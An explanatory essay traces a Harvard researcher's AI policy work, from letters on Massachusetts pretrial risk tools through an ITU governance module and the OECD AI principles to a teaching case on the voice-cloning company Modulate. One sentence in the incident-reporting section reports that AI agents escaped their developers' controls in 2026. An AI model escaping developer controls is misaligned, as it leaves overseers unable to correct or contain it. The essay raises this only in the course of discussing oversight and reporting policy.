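Budish also took a public position on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. In October 2017 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that required the state to adopt one of these risk assessment tools, which use statistics to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court.

On 9 November, eleven researchers from Harvard and MIT, including Budish, wrote to the legislature in their individual capacities. Most were involved in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. In *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017), they accepted that these tools might sometimes improve on existing practice. They asked the state to study the tools before requiring one or, at the very least, before building or buying one.

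The bill had a single sentence on eliminating bias, which the signatories thought was far too little. They warned that every tool involves certain trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, and that apparently neutral facts can stand in for race. For that reason, California was already considering a ban on using housing and employment status. The signatories wanted Massachusetts to set its own fairness criteria, compare each tool's predictions with what defendants did, and regularly check whether its errors fell more heavily on one race or gender. An independent group would oversee the checks.

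They were also concerned about how judges would interpret the scores. The threshold for "high risk" is a policy choice, but a computer-generated score can make it look like a fact. Most tools also failed to distinguish between kinds of risk. A defendant who might miss court because of mental illness needs different treatment from one who might commit a violent crime, but the tools could label both simply as high risk.

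Buying risk tools from private companies could also cause the kind of problems local governments had with electronic voting machines. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, many bought machines that proved unreliable, under contracts they couldn't easily leave, from vendors who used intellectual property claims to obstruct audits. The signatories saw strong arguments for developing risk tools publicly instead.

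The letter takes a tougher position on secrecy than the explanation paper, which is from the same month and also carries Budish's name. Under the paper's proposal, a company could keep its system closed if outsiders could test its decisions. The letter ruled out any tool that the state could not inspect, audit and improve. The two positions are compatible because a state that jails people has less excuse for secrecy than a bank, and because explaining individual scores would not show whether a tool was accurate across the whole population.

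In February 2018, while the two chambers were reconciling their bills, Budish signed a second letter, *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*. In it, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues now said plainly that a mandate was the wrong approach and that the time was "ripe for study". They warned that institutional inertia could make a tool hard to abandon. They backed the House's plan for a commission to study the tools, according to Trickery (2018). The final law, which the governor signed in April, included the commission and dropped the mandate.

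The letters may have helped, but other people were pressing for the same result. In *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package* (2017), state senator Will Brownsberger attributed the retreat from the Senate's wider bail plan to steady criticism from expected supporters and to a fear that judges would impose more conditions on people awaiting trial. His account doesn't mention the researchers. The Massachusetts Bail Fund, a charity that posts bail for poor defendants, had also opposed the risk tool.

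In July 2019, twenty-seven researchers took a harder line, saying that pretrial risk tools had serious technical flaws. They included Jonathan Zittrain, who had signed both Massachusetts letters. The Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns* (2019) states that no available tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's.

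That December, the Massachusetts bail reform special commission's *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019) did not recommend the tools "at this time". The reason was largely practical, since judges were already doing fairly well. They held about 9% of defendants before trial in 2016, and 86% of those they released made every court date. State law also bars judges from considering dangerousness when they set bail, so a tool for that purpose could predict only missed court dates. The commission shared the researchers' concern about bias, since many tools rely on arrest records. It also objected that vendors often keep their methods secret, which makes it hard for defence lawyers to challenge a score.

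## Helping governments and companies put AI governance into practice

The Massachusetts letters dealt with one bill and one kind of tool. In July 2018 Budish, Gasser and Amar Ashar, also of the Berkman Klein Center, wrote advice for officials deciding what to do about AI in general. It was for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, which was about to host a symposium for the heads of national regulators with AI high on the agenda (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018).

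### Three reasons not to write one framework

*Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance* (Gasser, Budish and Ashar, 2018) draws on interviews, policy documents and workshops in places such as Seoul, Hong Kong and Italy. It was one of four modules on AI and development, and the ITU invited comments on the draft until 30 July. The module describes all three authors as members of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

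Officials were already hearing many proposals, from a new robotics agency to companies' own ethical codes. Gasser and colleagues thought it unrealistic, "at least for the time being", to replace this patchwork with a single comprehensive framework. They gave three reasons:

- **Nobody knew enough about AI's effects.** Beyond unemployment and GDP, there were few reliable measures of what AI was doing to society.
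- **Researchers were still working out what to ask.** Before a government regulates software that removes hate speech, for example, it has to define hate speech and decide how many mistakes it will accept.
- **AI was entering fields that already had rules.** Medicine and cars have their own regulators, and the GDPR limited the data that companies could use for machine learning, although it isn't an AI law.

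Research can fill gaps in knowledge, but medicine and cars will always have their own rules, so anyone who writes a general AI law has to fit it around those rules.

The module instead proposed developing the pieces separately and making sure they worked together. To show where each piece belongs, it used a three-layer model that Gasser published with Virgilio Almeida in 2017. The technical layer covers standards for how algorithms collect, use and manage data. The ethical layer covers principles, including human rights. The social and legal layer covers the institutions that regulate AI systems. For a bank that scores loan applicants with software, these might be a standard format for recording decisions, a principle against racial discrimination, and a regulator that can fine the bank.

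Gasser and colleagues compared the model to a library with shelves for books that nobody has written yet. The model can help an official notice a missing piece, such as a regulator to enforce a standard. It doesn't show which piece to build first, or which should take priority when two conflict.

Budish gave a different reason under his own name a month later. After talking to policymakers, he wrote in the Berkman Klein Center's *Helping Global Policymakers Navigate AI’s Challenges and Opportunities* (2018), "Many regulators did not want or need a grand governance framework for AI." They wanted practical steps to close the gaps that worried them. H2O's *Regulating Digital Technology*, a reading list for first-year Harvard law students, included the whole essay in autumn 2020. Because Budish signed the essay alone, it is better evidence of his own thinking than the module is. But what regulators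 want may not work best. An agency with few experts has reason to prefer small steps even if a comprehensive law would protect the public better.

### The claim after 2018

The EU adopted a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, six years after the module. This shows that a broad framework was possible by then, but it doesn't contradict the module's claim about 2018. The Act also leaves the GDPR and many other laws in place, so it is more like a very large part of a patchwork than a single framework for everything. Global governance remained a patchwork too. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, none of them truly global and comprehensive.

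Gasser and colleagues also made the stronger claim that a comprehensive framework was inadvisable, and the history of the AI Act gives it some support. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them before the Act passed. A law written in 2018 would probably have needed even more changes. But legislators can amend an imperfect law, and until they pass one, companies largely set their own rules.

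*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, but none was law on 4 December 2026. This only weakly supports the module's claim. Lobbying or party politics could explain the delay just as well as the module's three reasons, and a frontier AI bill is much narrower than a framework for all AI. "For the time being" also has no end date, so no later law could prove the claim wrong.

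Some people at Budish's old centre still prefer not to regulate AI as a single subject. In a 2026 interview for Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, a member of the centre said that policymakers should mostly shape the incentives and oversight for developing technology instead of governing each kind of system, but was worried about autonomous AI agents.

### Tools for four problems

Most AI expertise is in a handful of companies, which makes it hard for officials to predict what a policy will do. Gasser and colleagues call this gap "information asymmetry." The same problem had already arisen in encryption policy. In 2016, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, two US senators proposed a bill that would in effect have banned secure web browsers.

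Governments can't match the salaries AI companies pay, so the module recommends short "tours of duty" that appeal to engineers' sense of civic responsibility. The US Digital Service recruits this way. Ideally these engineers report directly to the head of an agency, so they don't spend their short stay learning how the bureaucracy works. Governments can also look for experts they already employ. The World Bank, for example, built SkillFinder, a network to help staff find expertise among its 27,000 employees, consultants and alumni.

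These tools help officials understand AI in general, but none forces a company to disclose anything. A visiting engineer can explain how AI agents work, but not what a particular agent did inside a company last week. After AI agents escaped their developers' controls in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wanted mandatory incident reporting. The EU already requires incident reporting, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the requirement has key limitations.

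Even well-informed officials often can't act alone, because companies control the technology and its effects span many fields. Self-driving cars, for example, affect road safety, jobs, traffic and the environment. The module recommends working with companies and civil society, and draws on the 2015 study of governance groups for advice on how to do so. It suggests that participants start by agreeing on vocabulary, since a word like "function" means different things to programmers and regulators.

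Governments can also consult the public on a draft law. Brazil did this for its internet bill of rights through blogs and online comments between October 2009 and May 2010, and most participants came to see the law as unusually legitimate. That success may be hard to repeat with AI, because people can comment usefully on a right to privacy without training, but a standard for testing AI models would draw comments mainly from the companies that build them.

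The third issue in the module is the digital divide. AI depends on data and fast networks, so places that have both will benefit first. When governments sell the radio spectrum that mobile networks use, they can push companies to serve poorer areas. In 2012 Brazil required buyers of 4G spectrum to cover rural areas. But asking too much can deter buyers. In 2016 India set prices well above market value and sold only 40% of the spectrum on offer. A town can also build its own network, as Concord, Massachusetts, did for $3.9 million after large telecoms companies refused to provide broadband there.

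Better networks don't guarantee fair results. Some lenders in developing countries give people without bank accounts credit scores based on how they use their phones. If a family shares one phone, an applicant's score may reflect a relative's phone use.

The last concern is competition. Large companies train AI on their users' data, which improves their products and attracts more users, who supply more data. A government can help smaller rivals by setting up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products without meeting every rule. Starting in 2016, Hong Kong's banking regulator let banks and technology firms pilot nearly 30 products this way. The regulator also learns about the technology, but customers bear the risk that a suspended rule was needed.

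Gasser and colleagues also favour principles over rules. A rule might require vehicles to stay at least 200 feet apart, while a principle would require "a safe distance". The principle will still apply when technology changes, but a carmaker can't be sure what it means until a regulator or court decides. Favouring principles is therefore in tension with the module's advice to make standards clearer so that companies can plan.

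Gasser and colleagues acknowledge such contradictions and attribute them to the trade-offs of governing. That is reasonable, but it leaves an official on a small budget with a long list of options and no information about their costs. Many of the examples also show only that a government tried something, not whether it worked, and they often come from telecoms or finance rather than AI.

### The OECD principles and the UN plan

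Budish and Gasser also served on the expert group that prepared proposals for the OECD AI Principles. The OECD lists 55 members, including government officials, trade unionists, privacy campaigners and staff of IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Budish was one of 13 "invited experts". He was neither the chair nor a moderator of the subgroups on what AI is and on the life cycle of AI systems.

The OECD reviewed and developed the group's proposals before 42 countries adopted the principles on 22 May 2019, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019). Because so many people contributed, it is impossible to trace any sentence to Budish. He appears as a senior researcher in the participant list but as assistant director for research in the centre's June 2019 notice, so he had probably been promoted by then.

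The principles are that:

- AI should benefit people and the planet;
- AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity;
- people should be able to understand and challenge the results of AI systems;
- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycles;
- those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for them.

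The principle on understanding and challenging results has the same aim as the 2017 explanation paper but is much less specific. A bank could claim to follow the principle by publishing a general description of its software, while under the paper's test it would have to show how particular facts affected a particular refusal.

The OECD's AI principles are not legally binding, but such standards can still shape laws. The OECD's privacy guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*. The G20 group of large economies drew on the OECD's AI principles when it adopted its own in June 2019.

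Budish's OECD biography also credits him with contributing to a UN "System Wide Action Plan for AI". This is almost certainly the UN Chief Executives Board's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019), an internal plan for how UN agencies can help countries build capacity to use AI. It prioritizes developing countries, especially the people the Board calls the "bottom one billion".

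The best evidence of Budish's contribution is a footnote in the plan's French version, where the UN Chief Executives Board credits him and Gasser with an August 2018 report, written as part of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. A UN committee then asked the ITU to finish the plan with other agencies, and approved it in April 2019. Budish therefore supplied material for the plan, but UN staff seem to have completed it.

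### Guidance for companies

A principle of accountability doesn't tell a company what to do on Monday morning. The OECD tried to fill this gap in 2026 with its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, in which Budish has no known part. Due diligence here is a company's continuing effort to find and deal with harm that it causes or is linked to. The guidance has six steps. For the bank with the loan software, they might look like this:

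1. The bank adopts a policy on responsible AI and makes managers responsible for it.
2. It checks for harm, such as software that wrongly refuses more applicants of one race.
3. It fixes the software or stops using it.
4. It monitors whether the fix worked.
5. It reports what it found and did.
6. It reconsiders the applications that it wrongly refused, or compensates the applicants.

The accountability principle covers companies that develop, deploy or operate AI. The guidance also covers those that supply data, computing power or money, so the investors behind the loan software would have to do their own checks.

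The OECD thinks its approach is more thorough than other frameworks on consulting the people affected and on remedies for harm. Remedies are especially important because without them a company can document its mistakes and still do nothing for the people it harmed. The guidance is voluntary, but governments that support the OECD's standards for multinational companies create some pressure by maintaining contact points that deal with alleged violations. A company that ignores the guidance may still risk little more than its reputation, unless it also breaks a law.

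Small companies are supposed to carry out due diligence too, in proportion to their size and to the severity of the harm. The OECD encourages them to share the costs through industry schemes. This is sensible for a shop that buys a chatbot, but less helpful to a tiny company whose own invention could do serious harm.

### The Modulate case

*Skin in the Game*, a teaching case by Gordon and Budish, is about the company Modulate. Carter Huffman and Mike Pappas, friends from MIT, founded it in 2017 to sell "voice skins", which make one person's voice sound like another's in real time. A user could sound like a child, an old man or a monster, according to *What if you could Photoshop your voice?*, an episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?* with the founders.

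Modulate used generative adversarial networks, in which two AI systems train against each other. One produces artificial voices and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so the first has to become more convincing. The resulting system could match almost anyone's timbre. The founders feared misuse, and impersonation is the obvious danger. A thief who sounded like a company's chief executive could phone the accounts department and ask for a money transfer.

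They had very little money and few staff to prevent this, and they also had to satisfy investors and stay ahead of competitors. A company in that position has several options, all with drawbacks:

- It can sell only to customers it has vetted, and lose other sales.
- It can refuse to copy a real person's voice without consent, but then it has to check that the consent is genuine.
- It can hide a signal in the audio that identifies it as artificial, though this protects only people whose phone or bank checks for the signal.
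- It can delay the product, but a less careful rival may release one first.

Modulate worked with game developers first, which was fairly safe because players expect one another to be in disguise. Starting with games would not have kept the technology safe forever, because the founders' long-term plans went far beyond them.

Gordon and Budish wrote the case for class discussion, with a teaching note and a background primer, and they don't endorse Modulate or any particular approach. Students take the founders' place, and a model answer would let them skip the hard part, which is deciding how much income to give up for protection that may not work. The case grew out of workshops that the Berkman Klein Center had held with companies and public bodies since 2018, so the disclaimer helps show that it isn't an advertisement. The drawback is that a founder who must decide this week gets practice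 in making such decisions, but no advice. The Berkman Klein Center dates the case 11 January 2021, a year later than Harvard DASH does, perhaps because the centre put the toolkit online later.

Modulate went on to sell ToxMod, software that detects abusive speech in voice chat. The games company Activision began using it in 2023, according to *Hearing the Problem*, a later teaching case about Modulate from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Activision and Modulate, which both had an interest in a good result, reported that the number of players exposed to severe abuse in voice chat fell by about 50% between late August and October. ToxMod also raises a privacy problem that voice skins didn't, because it has to listen to what players say.
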